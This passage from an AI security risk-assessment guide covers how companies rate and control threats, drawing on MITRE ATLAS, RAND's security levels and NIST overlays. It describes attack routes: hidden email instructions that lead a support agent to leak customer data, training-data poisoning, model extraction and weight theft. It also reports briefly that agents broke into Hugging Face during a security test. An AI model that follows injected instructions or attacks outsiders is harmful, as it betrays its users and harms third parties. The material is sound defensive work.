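The rating for **indirect prompt injection** is based on the individual steps of the attack on company A's support agent. MITRE rates hiding instructions, misusing tools and leaking data as Demonstrated, and crafting malicious prompts in general as Realized. Evidence for each step doesn't prove that the steps work in sequence against this agent, so company A needs its own test. OWASP's high ranking of prompt injection makes its relevance at least Predicted. A reliable report of a theft from a comparable agent would raise both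 ratings.

MITRE rates **poisoning of training data** as Realized, but its entry covers adding, removing or changing examples, altering labels, and manipulating the feedback a model learns from. An incident of one kind is weak evidence for another. If company B fine-tuned its model on customers' ratings of its answers, any customer could try to poison it. If it used only internal documents that three employees can edit, an attacker would need one of those employees or a stolen account. Company B should therefore find out how attackers reached the data in the recorded cases before it relies on the rating.

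In **model extraction**, an attacker sends a model many queries and trains another model to imitate its answers. MITRE also rates this threat as Realized. Company B's customers already have the access they need, and they have a clear motive, because a working copy would free them from paying for each query. But the model may not be worth copying this way. If company B's fine-tuning only slightly improved a public model, a competitor might find it cheaper to do the same work than to buy the answers.

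**Membership inference** means working out whether a particular record was in a model's training data. Its rating is Feasible, but it belongs to a broader technique, extracting private information through a model's query interface, that is rated Realized. The broader technique also includes model extraction, so a team that read only its rating would overrate membership inference. According to MITRE, some versions of membership inference use a substitute model and others use statistics of the model's prediction scores. If company B's service returns only text, without prediction scores, an attacker has less information to use. Motive also depends on the data. Learning that a named person's record was in a clinic's fine-tuning set could reveal an illness, but nobody gains much by learning that a fine-tuning set included a product manual.

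An assessor could reasonably reach different conclusions about indirect prompt injection and membership inference, even if both are classed as "Predicted". An attacker needs only an email account to attempt indirect prompt injection, which could expose many customers' details. Membership inference requires an attacker who already suspects that a particular record is in the training data and wants to confirm it.

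### Rating feasibility without a probability

Feasibility ratings usually depend heavily on who assigns them. Huang, Halak and Kang (2026), in *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework*, try to reduce this dependence by computing feasibility from a system's visible controls. They state that the result "is not a probability, likelihood, or forecast of incident frequency".

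Their framework assumes three kinds of attacker and defines each by position:

- A *supply chain adversary* can influence the software, build process or model files that go into the system.
- An *API level attacker* can send requests to the running service through its normal interface, but cannot see inside the model or change its code.
- An *insider with authorised data access* can read, add or alter training or operational data within the permitted process.

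The framework assumes that an attacker who has reached the relevant position can try as often as they like. It doesn't account for who these attackers are or what they want. In company A's case, the stranger who sends emails most resembles the API-level attacker, but never contacts the model directly. Company B could face all three.

An assessor scores each of 62 controls from 0 to 3 by inspecting specified evidence, such as a configuration file. For limits on the number of requests, for instance, 0 means no limit, 1 a fixed limit, 2 a separate limit for each customer and 3 a limit that adapts to behaviour. The software then calculates the strength of each defence that ATLAS recommends. Some of the controls behind a defence are mandatory, and others can substitute for one another. The defence is as strong as its weakest mandatory control or its strongest substitute, whichever is weaker.

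For each attack technique, Huang and colleagues divide the defences into core ones, which directly block the attack, and optional ones, which add further protection. The feasibility rating follows from fixed rules:

- **3**, the highest, if any core defence is missing.
- **2** if every core defence exists, but at least one scores only 1 or an optional defence is missing.
- **1** if every core defence scores at least 2, but at least one scores exactly 2 or an optional defence scores only 1.
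- **0** if every core defence scores 3 and every optional one at least 2.

Suppose company B uses the rules to rate model extraction. Huang and colleagues suggest access control and request limits as core defences against it, and monitoring as an optional one. If each defence depends on a single control, the rating changes as follows.

| Company B's situation | Access control | Request limit | Abuse detection | Feasibility |
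|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permissions by role, no request limit | 2 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Fixed limit added | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Separate limit for each customer | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Simple alarm for unusual use added | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

The third row shows a limitation of the rules. Separate limits for each customer would probably make extraction slower, but the rating stays at 2 because company B has no abuse detection.

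In one of several tests of the framework, Huang and colleagues used a program to search for scores that would break the rules, for example by making an attack more feasible when a control became stronger. The program found none in 302 checks. This is good evidence that the software follows its rules, but it doesn't show whether the rules describe real attacks.

They then rated 54 techniques against five open-source AI projects, using 15 controls that are visible in a public code repository. In a simulation, they raised up to eight controls to the top score in each project. The number of techniques rated 0 rose to nine in every project. But the number rated 3 stayed at 19 in KServe and 25 in vLLM, two systems for running models, because core defences outside the simulation were still missing. When they added a software inventory and automatic code scanning to copies of KServe and vLLM, the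 rating of one technique in each fell from 1 to 0.

All 54 techniques got the highest rating for a small demonstration project that classifies cassava leaves. The project's control scores were all 0, because the framework counts a control as absent when there is no evidence of it. This rule is cautious and makes the result easy to check, but the rating can reflect poor documentation as much as weak security. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that many controls leave no trace in a public repository, so their method may overstate feasibility.

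The ratings are deterministic only once the scores are set. Two assessors who scored KServe and vLLM independently gave identical scores in 18 of 30 cases and differed by more than one level in only one. Huang and colleagues think such differences are unlikely to dominate the results. There is reason for more doubt, because in seven of the 12 disagreements one assessor scored a control as missing and the other did not. If a core defence depends on that control, this difference alone can decide whether an attack gets the highest rating. Recomputing every feasibility rating from the second assessor's scores would show how much the disagreements affect the results.

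The choice of rules also affects the scores. When Huang and colleagues made every relevant control mandatory, all 54 techniques scored 3 in all five projects, both before and after the simulated improvements, so rules this strict can't be used to distinguish a well-defended project from a neglected one.

The framework's rating is not presented as a probability, since nobody could support such a number. An assessor can assign a rating without incident statistics or a theory of an attacker's motives. Another assessor can trace the rating to the files it is based on, and a company can compare its system before and after a change.

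The drawback is that a company cannot use the rating to predict which threats to expect. An attack that nobody wants to carry out can get the same 3 as one that criminals use regularly. The rating rules also don't account for how difficult the attack is. Company B's model could score 3 for both poisoning and membership inference if it lacked a core defence against each, even though the evidence for the two differs greatly. The ratings are ranks, so 3 doesn't mean three times as feasible as 1. Huang and colleagues nevertheless multiply feasibility by impact and add up the results to compare projects, although they call the total a heuristic and treat it as secondary. Multiplying such a total by a sum of money would not give a sound estimate of annual loss.

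The framework is most useful for showing where a system lacks defences. A company still needs evidence that an attack works and a reason to think someone would use it.

### Attacks that nobody noticed

A threat can look less credible than it is because attacks have gone unnoticed. A lack of recorded incidents therefore deserves less weight when an attack would be hard to notice.

Suppose company B thinks there was a 20 per cent chance that someone attacked it in a certain way last year, and then finds no trace of such an attack. If its monitoring catches 90 per cent of these attacks, the chance that one took place falls to about 2 per cent. If its monitoring catches only 5 per cent, the chance is still about 19 per cent, so company B has learned almost nothing from finding no trace.

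Several attacks on AI systems are hard to notice. Model extraction and membership inference can consist of queries that look like ordinary use. MITRE points out that an attacker can check whether an attack works with very few queries, or on a copy that the victim never sees. The effects of poisoning may remain in a model after the poisoned data is gone, so investigators may see the model misbehave without an obvious cause. A company is much more likely to notice the loss of $25 million. Incident records therefore probably overrepresent attacks that cause visible losses.

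Threat catalogues also depend on who contributes to them. Cunningham and Dotter thank 16 organisations for their help with the recent expansion of ATLAS, including five banks and several security firms. Such organisations can afford to employ people to look for attacks. A small retailer may not realise that it has had an incident, or may prefer not to discuss it. The expansion also made it easier to submit cases and produced a first rapid report on a new incident. These changes should bring known attacks into ATLAS sooner, but they don't help with attacks that nobody detected.

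Companies can still use incident records. A well-documented attack on a similar system is a good reason to raise a threat's rating. A lack of recorded incidents is a reason to lower the rating only if the company can explain how it, or a similar organization, would have noticed them.

### Access that a real attacker may not have

Researchers sometimes give themselves advantages that an outsider would lack. According to MITRE, attacks that use full access to a model are the most effective, while attacks that can only query it are generally less effective and need more queries. If a company keeps its model's weights secret, an experiment that used the weights is poor evidence of what a paying customer could do.

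The remedy is to write down the access the experiment required and compare it with the system's access list. If nobody on the list has that access or could plausibly get it, the threat is only "argued" for this system, however impressive the experiment was.

Before lowering the rating, though, the assessor should check whether an attacker could practise on a substitute. Someone could develop an attack on the public model that company B adapted, then try it on company B's version. Company A's attacker could open an account with the same model host and practise there. MITRE notes that systems built on the same hosted model share its weaknesses, and it rates attackers' collection of public models, data and related files as Realized. Access to something similar is often enough, so the secrecy of the company's own weights is not enough on its own to dismiss the threat.

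### New attacks and imaginary ones

If a company calls a threat credible only after an incident has occurred, its controls will come too late for the first victims. A new kind of attack may have no past incidents, and the first may involve the company itself. A company following this rule would probably have ignored the risk of AI agents attacking outsiders during a security test until July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

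A sound argument can be enough to make a threat credible without a past attack, if each step of the argument has support. Company A knows that its agent meets all three preconditions in the catalogue entry. Even without a test or an incident, this makes a strong case that a stranger could use the agent to steal data. NIST's scale also allows an organisation to consider threats that a trusted source has only predicted.

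The opposite policy, admitting any attack that someone can imagine, also fails. *Evaluation of Comprehensive Taxonomies for Information Technology Threats* warns that a list of every possible hazard can overwhelm analysts when an organisation's risk management is immature. It advises matching the number of threats to that maturity. A two-person team with 400 entries will probably examine none of them well and give serious threats as little attention as fanciful ones.

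A workable minimum for a credible threat is a named source, a route that uses access the source has or could get, and evidence or an argument for each step. "An unknown flaw lets someone take over the model" meets none of these requirements. "A customer recovers another customer's prompt from shared memory on company B's server" meets the first two, and the team can look for evidence that the software keeps customers' data separate.

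Threats that aren't credible enough to require controls should go on a watch list. NIST similarly suggests that organisations move threats for which they have found no exploitable weakness to a separate table, spend no more time on them in the current assessment, and review them in the next one. This keeps the main list manageable, and the team doesn't have to rely on memory to reconsider a threat after a new discovery.

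### A record that justifies the rating

An assessor can fit the reasoning for one threat on a single page. Company A's record for the hidden-email attack might look like this (the test results are invented for this example).

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Threat and system | Hidden instructions in an email make the support agent disclose another customer's details; agent version 4.2 |
| Attacker's position | Outsider with an email account; can rehearse on the same hosted model |
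| Controls assumed | Existing filters and logs; no restriction yet on the lookup tool |
| Technical evidence | Hiding of instructions, tool misuse and data leakage each rated Demonstrated in the July 2026 release of ATLAS |
| Test on this system | 6 of 200 test emails succeeded |
| Relevance | Predicted; no attack found in company records or reported by two similar firms |
| Intent and opportunity | Customer details are useful for fraud; each attempt costs almost nothing |
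| Chance of noticing an attack | Low; staff rarely compare the account opened with the sender |
| Likelihood | No estimate; number of attempts unknown |
| Best argument against | No report found of a theft from a comparable agent |
| Judgement | Credible, because the attack worked in a test with access that any outsider has |
| Reasons to reconsider | A change of model, tools or permissions; a reported attack; new test results |

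The team should judge a threat's credibility as if the control under discussion were absent, and record separately how well the control works. Otherwise, after company A restricts the lookup tool, the same test may produce no successes, and someone might conclude that the threat is no longer credible and the restriction no longer necessary. The "Controls assumed" field prevents this common mistake. Company B would need the same caution if it used the feasibility rules of Huang and colleagues, because a rating of 0 under those rules can mean that strong defences are blocking a serious threat.

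A second person should then rate the threat from the evidence, without seeing the first person's judgement. If the two disagree, they should compare the fields one by one. If they disagree about whether the test was realistic, another test is needed. Whoever set the company's cut-off should settle any disagreement about how much evidence is enough.

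## Deciding when a credible threat requires a control

Deciding whether a credible threat requires a control is sometimes easy. Company A's restriction on its lookup tool costs little and blocks the theft, so nobody needs to estimate how often strangers will attempt it. A formal rule is useful when a control is expensive or slows people down, and colleagues disagree about whether the threat justifies it.

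Most organisations use one of four rules. They grade likelihood and impact in a matrix, compare the expected loss with the cost of a control, defend against a chosen kind of attacker, or require a control wherever the effect would be catastrophic. Some certifiers, such as HITRUST, instead choose controls by expert consensus. The four rules can give opposite answers for the same threat, so a company should choose both its rule and its cut-off for evidence in advance.

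### A matrix with a cut-off

A risk matrix is a table with grades of likelihood along one side and grades of impact along the other. Each cell contains a priority, such as "low", "medium" or "high". The team grades a threat on both scales, looks up the cell, and requires a control if the priority reaches a cut-off.

Risk matrices are based on the idea that a threat deserves more attention if it is more likely or more harmful. A team can apply this to dozens of threats in an afternoon without any statistics. *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008) lists terrorism, highway construction and climate change among the subjects they are used for. Standards such as the US military's MIL-STD-882C helped spread their use.

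The typical error is to rank a smaller risk above a larger one. Krisper (2021), in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, repeats Cox's example of two fuel leaks. One spills an ounce five times an hour, and the other spills ten pounds once a week. Under the military standard, the first leak rates "medium", because each ounce is negligible, and the second rates "high". But the first leak spills 52.5 pounds a week, over five times as much as the second.

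Company A could make the same mistake. Suppose its agent sends one customer's order details to another about once a week, which costs $2,000 each time, and a mass leak that would cost $500,000 has a 10 per cent chance of happening each year. On average, the mix-ups cost about $104,000 a year and the leak $50,000, but the leak would rank first in most matrices.

Cox calculates that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, perhaps less than 10 per cent. He also finds that matrices can do worse than chance when frequent hazards are mild and rare ones are severe. This pattern is probably common in security, where crude attacks arrive daily and well-prepared thefts are rare. The 10 per cent figure sounds worse than it is, because a matrix can put two threats in the right order even when its ratings don't guarantee that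 order. Still, a team should not rely on a matrix for close decisions, where the team most needs help.

The boundaries between grades can also decide the result. Krisper compares several ways of dividing a range from 0 to 100 into five grades. With equal steps, every probability up to 20 per cent gets the lowest grade. On a logarithmic scale, where each grade covers values ten times as large as the one below, probabilities above 1 and up to 10 per cent get the second-highest grade. An estimate of 2 to 10 per cent can therefore get either grade, depending on the scale. Many teams then multiply the probability grade by the impact grade, although both are only ranks.

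A small change in a score near a boundary can greatly change the amount of work required. Krisper gives the example of ISO 26262, the car industry's safety standard, where a slightly lower score in a borderline case can halve the effort of developing a product. This gives anyone with a deadline a reason to argue for the lower score.

Krisper wants organisations to give up risk matrices altogether. Cox asks only that they use matrices cautiously and carefully explain the judgements inside them, which is more realistic for a small company. A matrix is good enough for deciding which of 60 threats to examine first, but it is a poor basis for deciding whether to buy an expensive control. A company that uses one should at least write down the range of probabilities and losses that each grade covers.

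### Expected loss against cost

A company can avoid grades by asking whether a control prevents more loss than it costs. If *p* is the yearly probability of the harm without the control, *L* the loss, *r* the fraction by which the control cuts the probability, and *C* the control's yearly cost, the control pays for itself when

*p* × *r* × *L* > *C*

The break-even probability is therefore *C* ÷ (*r* × *L*). Insurers reason in much the same way, as do companies that use FAIR, a method that breaks risk down into how often losses occur and how large they are.

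Huwyler (2025), in *Standardized Threat Taxonomy for AI Security, Governance, and Regulatory Compliance*, offers a workflow for finding such numbers for AI systems. He calls it a six-step process but lists five steps:

1. Examine the system's architecture to see how exposed it is.
2. Choose the relevant threats from his taxonomy, which has 53 of them in nine domains, including misuse, poisoning, unreliable outputs and drift.
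3. Turn each threat into a concrete scenario, such as an outsider who uses prompt injection through the programming interface.
4. Estimate a range for the frequency and a range for the loss, using experts and past records. Treat each control as a reduction in one or the other.
5. Set aside a financial reserve and document the result.

Huwyler links each domain to the kinds of loss it can cause: confidentiality, integrity, availability, legal and reputational. This helps a team remember, for instance, that a leak of personal data can bring a fine as well as the cost of notifying customers.

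Frequency is harder to establish. Huwyler sorted 133 incidents from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports, covering late May to mid-November 2025. Misuse accounted for 61 per cent and unreliable outputs for 27 per cent. His taxonomy is a reasonable way to organise scenarios, because every incident fitted one of its domains. But a company cannot use the counts to estimate its yearly probability of an incident, because nobody knows how many similar systems ran without one. Huwyler also suspects that bias and drift look rare because companies seldom disclose them.

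Suppose Company B's engineers can copy its fine-tuned weights, and one of them might take a copy to a competitor. The company could require them to use a restricted interface that lets them run and test the model without being able to copy its weights.

| Quantity | Illustrative figure |
|---|---|
| Loss from one theft | $3 million |
| Cost of the interface | $90,000 a year |
| Reduction in the probability of theft | 60 per cent |
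| Yearly probability of theft without the interface | 2 to 10 per cent |

The break-even probability is $90,000 ÷ (0.6 × $3,000,000), or 5 per cent. If the true probability is 2 per cent, the interface prevents an average of $36,000 in losses a year and leaves the company $54,000 worse off. If it is 10 per cent, the interface prevents $180,000 and leaves the company $90,000 better off. The estimate of 2 to 10 per cent is therefore too wide to show whether the interface is worth its cost.

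Taking an average does not settle the question either, because the average depends on how plausible each value in the range is. If every value between 2 and 10 per cent is equally plausible, the average is 6 per cent, and the interface saves $18,000 a year more than it costs. But experts often think in multiples, and might consider a figure between 2 and 4 per cent as plausible as one between 4 and 8. The average is then about 4.97 per cent, and the interface costs roughly $500 a year more than it saves. The experts' range is the same in both cases, and they probably have no evidence about which values within it are more plausible.

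More research into the probability would have limited value for company B. If all values in the range are equally plausible, the company would do best to buy the interface, and would regret it only if the true probability were below 5 per cent. Knowing the exact probability would save it about $10,000 a year on average, so an expensive study would be a waste of money.

The other inputs deserve as much attention. The break-even would rise to 7.5 per cent if the interface cut the probability by only 40 per cent, and would fall to 2.5 per cent if a theft cost $6 million.

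An average also doesn't show how bad a single year could be. The $3 million might be the average of a 90% chance of losing $1 million and a 10% chance of losing $21 million, which could close the company. Simulation can show this range of losses. *Asset-centric Threat Modeling for AI-based Systems* (2024) describes a tool that estimates the risk remaining after controls by running a Monte Carlo simulation, which randomly generates thousands of possible outcomes from experts' estimates. Simulation can't improve those estimates. *Cyber risk quantification for adversarial machine learning attack* estimates an expected yearly loss of about $1.6 million from ransomware on one machine learning system, with a possibility of far larger losses.

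The financial reserve in Huwyler's last step needs similar care. One option he suggests is a reserve that losses would exceed in only one year in 20. For a single rare event, a small change in probability can move this reserve from zero to the full loss. If the theft has a 4 per cent annual chance and costs exactly $3 million, the reserve is zero, because a loss occurs in fewer than one year in 20. At 6 per cent, the reserve is the full $3 million.

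The most serious error under this rule is to leave out harm to other people. If a thief used company B's model to defraud strangers, the victims' losses would not appear in the calculation unless a court made company B pay. A company can include such losses, but it has little financial reason to.

### Defence against a named attacker

Nuclear security starts instead from a design basis threat, which describes the attackers that a nuclear site must be able to defeat, including their numbers, weapons, skills and help from insiders. A government authority writes the description, and the operator designs its guards, barriers and procedures to match. The operator does not have to estimate how likely such an attack is. US rules also do not require a nuclear power plant's operator to build defences specifically against an attack by an enemy state.

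In *Securing AI Model Weights*, the US research organisation RAND (2024) applied a similar idea to the theft of model weights. It defined five categories of attacker, based on the resources and skills behind an operation, and five matching security levels (SL1 to SL5).

| Level | Attackers that the system should usually stop | Examples of measures added |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted mass attacks | Multifactor authentication; access controls and logs |
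| SL2 | Professionals who make a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights stored only on servers; outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Interfaces that hinder copying; an insider-threat programme; two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-backed groups | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave; four independent layers |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network for stored weights; eight independent layers |

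RAND's team listed 38 ways to steal weights and consulted 32 experts to decide which measures belong at which level. The experts scored, from 1 to 5, how likely each category of attacker was to succeed with each method against an average technology company. A measure against a method generally went into the lowest level whose attackers scored above 1 for that method. Eight methods scored 1 for the three weaker categories of attacker and higher for at least one of the two strongest, so only companies that expect state-backed attackers need measures against them. The team then adjusted the levels through further rounds of consultation.

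The scores are rough summaries of opinion. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but differed widely about SL4 and SL5. Some thought the measures in SL3 would stop everyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. The lower levels are therefore a firmer basis for requirements than the higher ones.

A company that specifies which attacker it is defending against no longer has to justify an estimate of how likely an attack is, and it can see gaps in its defenses more easily. RAND points out that extra protection against one kind of attack does not make up for a weakness against another, so company B gains little from excellent software security if a technician can walk out with a disk.

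The typical error is to name the wrong attacker. A company may leave out someone with an obvious motive, or spend heavily on defending against attackers who will never come. RAND deliberately left open which of its security levels any model needs. In nuclear security a public authority decides which attackers to plan for, but company B would have to decide for itself unless a customer or regulator did so. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks developers to state which attackers their security is meant to stop.

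The rule also leaves out harm without an attacker, such as the mix-ups by company A's agent. RAND's levels are narrower still because they cover only weight theft, which excludes poisoning and most prompt injection.

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) has since extended the levels to the techniques and know-how behind AI models. It identifies 44 ways in which such knowledge can leak. The people consulted for it rated human sources, including employees' casual conversations, as highly feasible routes for every category of attacker. Unlike weights, which can be kept on a few guarded servers, this knowledge is spread across documents, chat messages and people's memories. The main remedy is to divide it so that few people have all of it.

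A company can protect its weights and its know-how at different levels. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of a company that protects its weights at the fourth level and its know-how at the second, because it thinks attackers are more interested in the weights. They also let each organisation decide what deserves protection.

SL5, the highest level, has received the most attention. In 2024 RAND thought it was not yet achievable and would probably require help from the national security community. Sella Nevo, who led RAND's work, has since proposed a national programme to reach it (*A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*). The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) turns the level into an overlay on NIST's catalogue of controls, with 43 controls in ten families and a target date of 2028 or 2029. Its first version concentrates on buildings, hardware and staff, because these require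 companies to plan years ahead. An assessor can check a company against the overlay's controls, which is not possible with only a description of an attacker.

### Severity first

A company can also list in advance the effects that are bad enough to require a control even if their likelihood is low or unknown. Any credible threat that could lead to one of these effects then needs a control, and the company uses likelihood only to choose which one.

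The case for this rule is that people know little about rare attacks. Suppose a threat could do $3 billion of harm and a team puts its yearly probability at one in 10,000, but could be wrong by a factor of 100. The expected loss is $300,000 a year if the team is right and $30 million if the true probability is one in 100, so the calculation gives little guidance. The team's estimate may also be too low, because national security experts told RAND that most of the highly resourced state attacks they knew about had never become public.

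Several fields use some version of the rule. MIL-STD-882C rates a catastrophic hazard "high" even when its likelihood is "remote", the second-lowest of five grades. European certification rules for large aircraft do not allow any single failure to cause a catastrophe, and separately limit its probability. The choice among NIST's low-, moderate- and high-impact baselines depends on how much harm a failure could do, not how often one will happen. RAND noted in 2024 that AI developers had also published policies that tie safeguards to what a model can do.

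Severity-first reasoning fits badly inside an ordinary matrix. Cox worked out the conditions a matrix must meet for its priorities to agree with the actual size of the risks. Krisper reproduces examples of matrices that meet these conditions, all with equal steps on both scales. In every example, the row for the lowest likelihood is "low" throughout, even for the worst harm. A company that wants protection against remote catastrophes should therefore say so in a separate rule. If it raises the priority of a few cells instead, the matrix will no longer rank risks by size, and readers may not notice why.

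The objection to this rule is that it takes money from threats that do more total harm. Company A's weekly mix-ups cost it $104,000 a year but would never qualify as catastrophic. The rule also requires a control without saying how strong the control must be, so it sets no limit on spending.

The most common error is probably calling too many threats catastrophic. Almost any threat can lead to a death through a long enough chain of events. A leaked address, for instance, could reach a violent former partner. A company can limit this error by restricting catastrophic effects to a short list, such as a death, the loss of an essential service or a loss that would close the business. Because some chains of events are realistic and others are far-fetched, it should also hold each step from the threat to the effect to the same standard of evidence as the threat itself.

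### The same theft under all four rules

Company B can now apply the other three rules to the engineer who might take its weights.

For the **matrix**, suppose the company grades a $3 million loss as 3 out of 5, multiplies that by the probability grade, and requires a control if the product is 10 or more. A probability of 2 to 10 per cent gets a 4 on the logarithmic scale, so the product is 12 and the company must install the interface. On the scale with equal steps, the same probability gets a 1, so the product is 3 and the company doesn't have to install it.

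Under the **named attacker** rule, the answer depends on whether company B has decided to defend against insiders. RAND leaves insiders out of SL2, although it calls them one of the biggest risks for a system at that level, and includes them in SL3. The SL3 measures include an interface that hinders copying. If company B chooses SL3, it needs the interface whatever the probability of theft, along with every other measure in the first three levels. These measures together would almost certainly cost far more than $90,000 a year.

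Under **severity first**, a $3 million loss that company B can survive does not require a control. A control is required if the $3 million figure includes a one-in-ten chance of a $21 million loss that would close the company.

| Rule | Does company B need the interface? | What decides it |
|---|---|---|
| Matrix | Yes on a logarithmic scale, no on one with equal steps | Where the grades begin and end |
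| Expected loss | Too close to call | Whether the yearly probability is above 5 per cent |
| Named attacker | Yes if the company defends against insiders | Who chooses the attacker, and how ambitiously |
| Severity first | No, unless a theft could close the company or do grave harm to others | The definition of "catastrophic" |

Each of these answers applies the rule correctly but depends on a choice somebody made before looking at this threat. That choice therefore belongs in the record.

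A company can sensibly start by checking for catastrophic effects, because an average can hide them. It should then name an attacker for any asset whose theft or misuse would mainly hurt outsiders, since its own losses would understate the harm. Expected loss suits most of the remaining threats, and the team can use a matrix to decide the order in which it reviews all of them. A company that uses several rules must explain which one it applied to each threat, but no single rule handles both frequent minor mistakes and rare disasters well.

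For company B, the harm from this theft is survivable and falls mostly on the company itself, so expected loss is the right rule, but it gives no clear answer. A close result is a good reason to look for a third option. Suppose company B could automatically block large transfers from the servers that hold the weights, and that this would cost $18,000 a year and cut the probability of theft by 30 per cent. The block breaks even if the probability of theft is 2 per cent, so it at least pays for itself across the whole estimated range. The interface would then cost another $72,000 a year for another 30 percentage points of reduction, which is worthwhile only if the probability of theft is above 8 per cent. Company B should probably install the block and leave the interface for later.

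The 30 per cent figure needs checking, however. RAND's experts argued heatedly about limits on how fast data can leave systems with access to the weights. Some considered them extremely useful and cheap, others ineffective and harmful to legitimate work. Company B should have someone try to get a large file past the block before relying on it.

### Recording the outcome

A decision about a credible threat can have five outcomes. For every outcome, the record should include the threat, the system version, the rule and cut-off, the estimates with their ranges, the controls the team assumed were already working, and who decided and when. The record also needs some details specific to each outcome.

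| Outcome | When it fits | What the record must add |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline suffices | Controls that every such system has already reduce the threat enough | Which baseline control acts on this threat, and evidence that it works here |
| Added control required | The chosen rule calls for more than the baseline | A control requirement that an assessor can check, an owner, a deadline, and any protection until then |
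| Compensating control accepted | The required control is impractical, and a substitute gives comparable protection | Why the required control is impractical, how the company tested the substitute, and when the exception ends |
| Risk accepted | The remaining risk is tolerable, or further controls would cost more than they save | The person who accepts it, the size of the remaining risk, who would bear the harm, and an end date |
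| Watch | The threat has become less credible, or cannot yet affect the system | What evidence or change would reopen the decision, who is looking out for it, and the next review date |

"Baseline suffices" is the easiest outcome to record carelessly. Company B's baseline may require access controls on sensitive files, but those controls don't prevent theft by an engineer whose job includes opening them. Whoever records this outcome has to explain how the baseline control would stop that particular theft.

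A compensating control must act against the same attacker and the same route as the control it replaces. If company B had committed to SL3 but could not build the interface this year, the block on large transfers might be an acceptable substitute, because it also hinders an engineer trying to copy the weights. Better office locks would not be an acceptable substitute. The exception should have an end date even if the substitute works well, since the obstacle to building the original control may disappear.

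Only someone with enough authority to answer for the loss should accept a risk. An engineer trying to meet a launch date should not be able to accept a $3 million risk on the company's behalf. If the risk falls on customers, even the chief executive cannot simply accept it. The company has to tell the customers, reduce the risk, or show that the law and its contracts allow it to proceed.

With the block in place, company B's acceptance might read as follows:

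> The chief executive accepts, until 30 June 2027, the remaining risk that an engineer will steal the fine-tuned weights. The estimated chance of this is 1.4 to 7 per cent a year, with a loss of about $3 million. The acceptance ends early if the block on large transfers fails a test, if more than eight people can open the weights, or if a new version of the model could help someone do serious harm outside the company.

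The acceptance should lapse on that date unless the chief executive reviews current evidence and renews it. Automatic renewal would make a temporary decision permanent without anyone having decided to do so.

Somebody should also review all the accepted risks together, because the person who signs off on one may not know about the others. Each acceptance may be reasonable on its own, but if a company accepts 20 independent risks, each with a 5 per cent chance of causing harm in a year, the chance that at least one causes harm that year is about 64 per cent (1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 0.64).

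## Mapping threats to control requirements

When a company decides that a threat needs a control beyond the baseline, it has to choose the control and state exactly what that control must do. Published mappings help with the choice because they identify which controls in a long catalogue are relevant to each attack. NIST's overlay project and MITRE's SAFE-AI both do this for SP 800-53, NIST's general catalogue of security and privacy controls, but their results differ more than one might expect.

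### NIST's overlay method

NIST (2026) set out its method in an annotated outline for a workshop in January. The outline concerns predictive AI, meaning models that classify things or forecast outcomes. NIST develops the overlay in three steps:

1. Map the attacks in the 2025 edition of its taxonomy to controls in SP 800-53.
2. Identify the controls that the organisation should already have, because they belong to the moderate-impact baseline.
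3. Tailor the controls to the use case.

NIST chose two use cases. In one, a model predicts equipment failures from sensor data and orders maintenance. In the other, a model screens job applicants' CVs, and the employer updates it after interviews and hires. Data poisoning is an obvious threat to the CV-screening model, because a recruiter could record false interview results so that it learns to favour applicants from a friend's agency.

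The taxonomy's code for data poisoning is NISTAML.013. Two of the 11 controls that NIST worked out as examples carry this code. The first is AC-06, least privilege, which gives people and programs only the access they need. The second is SA-11(02), which requires developers to model threats and analyse vulnerabilities. The number in brackets marks an enhancement, which is an addition to a base control.

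The moderate baseline includes AC-06 but not SA-11(02), so an employer that has implemented the baseline should already restrict access but would have to add the threat modelling.

**Tailoring.** NIST adds guidance on what each control means for a predictive AI system. Its record for AC-06 looks like this, slightly shortened.

| Field | NIST's entry for AC-06 |
|---|---|
| Control | AC-06, Least Privilege |
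| In the moderate baseline | Yes |
| Life-cycle phase | Continuous |
| Assumptions | The organisation may already manage access to the AI system through its company-wide identity system |
| Tailoring | Give users, services, models and pipelines the minimum rights they need. Consider separate identities for training pipelines, the running model and monitoring agents. Limit service accounts to particular datasets, model files and computing resources |
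| Attack identifiers | NISTAML.011 (model poisoning) and NISTAML.013 (data poisoning) |

The tailoring is not finished, because this guidance mentions neither sensors nor CVs. The employer would still have to work out that recruiters should record results only for candidates they interviewed. That rule would stop a dishonest recruiter from tampering with colleagues' records, but not from lying about his own candidates. The threat modelling in SA-11(02) is more likely to expose this gap, since a good threat model identifies who can influence the training data.

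The "Yes" in the baseline field means that AC-06 is part of the moderate baseline, which NIST assumes the organisation has fully implemented. NIST asked reviewers to suggest alternatives to this assumption. A private firm like company B may never have implemented the baseline, and would then have to add AC-06 itself. Even a federal agency may apply least privilege to its staff but forget its training pipeline, which is presumably why NIST adds guidance to a control that the agency should already have.

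Five of the 11 examples are in the moderate baseline. NIST adds discussion to all 11 but does not change the wording of any control. It suggests values for a blank in only one, RA-05, which covers vulnerability scanning.

The attack identifiers don't cover every threat that a control's guidance addresses. NIST's guidance on automated monitoring, SI-04(02), mentions detecting poisoning attempts, and its guidance on denial of service, SC-05(03), covers incoming data that could corrupt the model's data. Both records list only the code NISTAML.031. A team that searched for NISTAML.013 would miss both controls, so it should read the guidance as well.

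NIST calls the examples illustrative and lists 48 more controls it might include. It planned to publish drafts of the method and of the predictive AI overlay by the third quarter of fiscal year 2026 (April to June 2026). NIST had earlier planned to release a first public draft near the start of that fiscal year. On 2 December 2026, its project page still listed no draft and no outline newer than January's. NIST plans to finish the series in 2027 if it has the resources.

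Company A runs an agent and company B adapts a generative model. NIST has reserved later volumes for both uses, so neither company can simply adopt the example controls. Both can copy the method now, and NIST lets organisations take as many or as few of its suggestions as suit them.

### SAFE-AI and its table of threats

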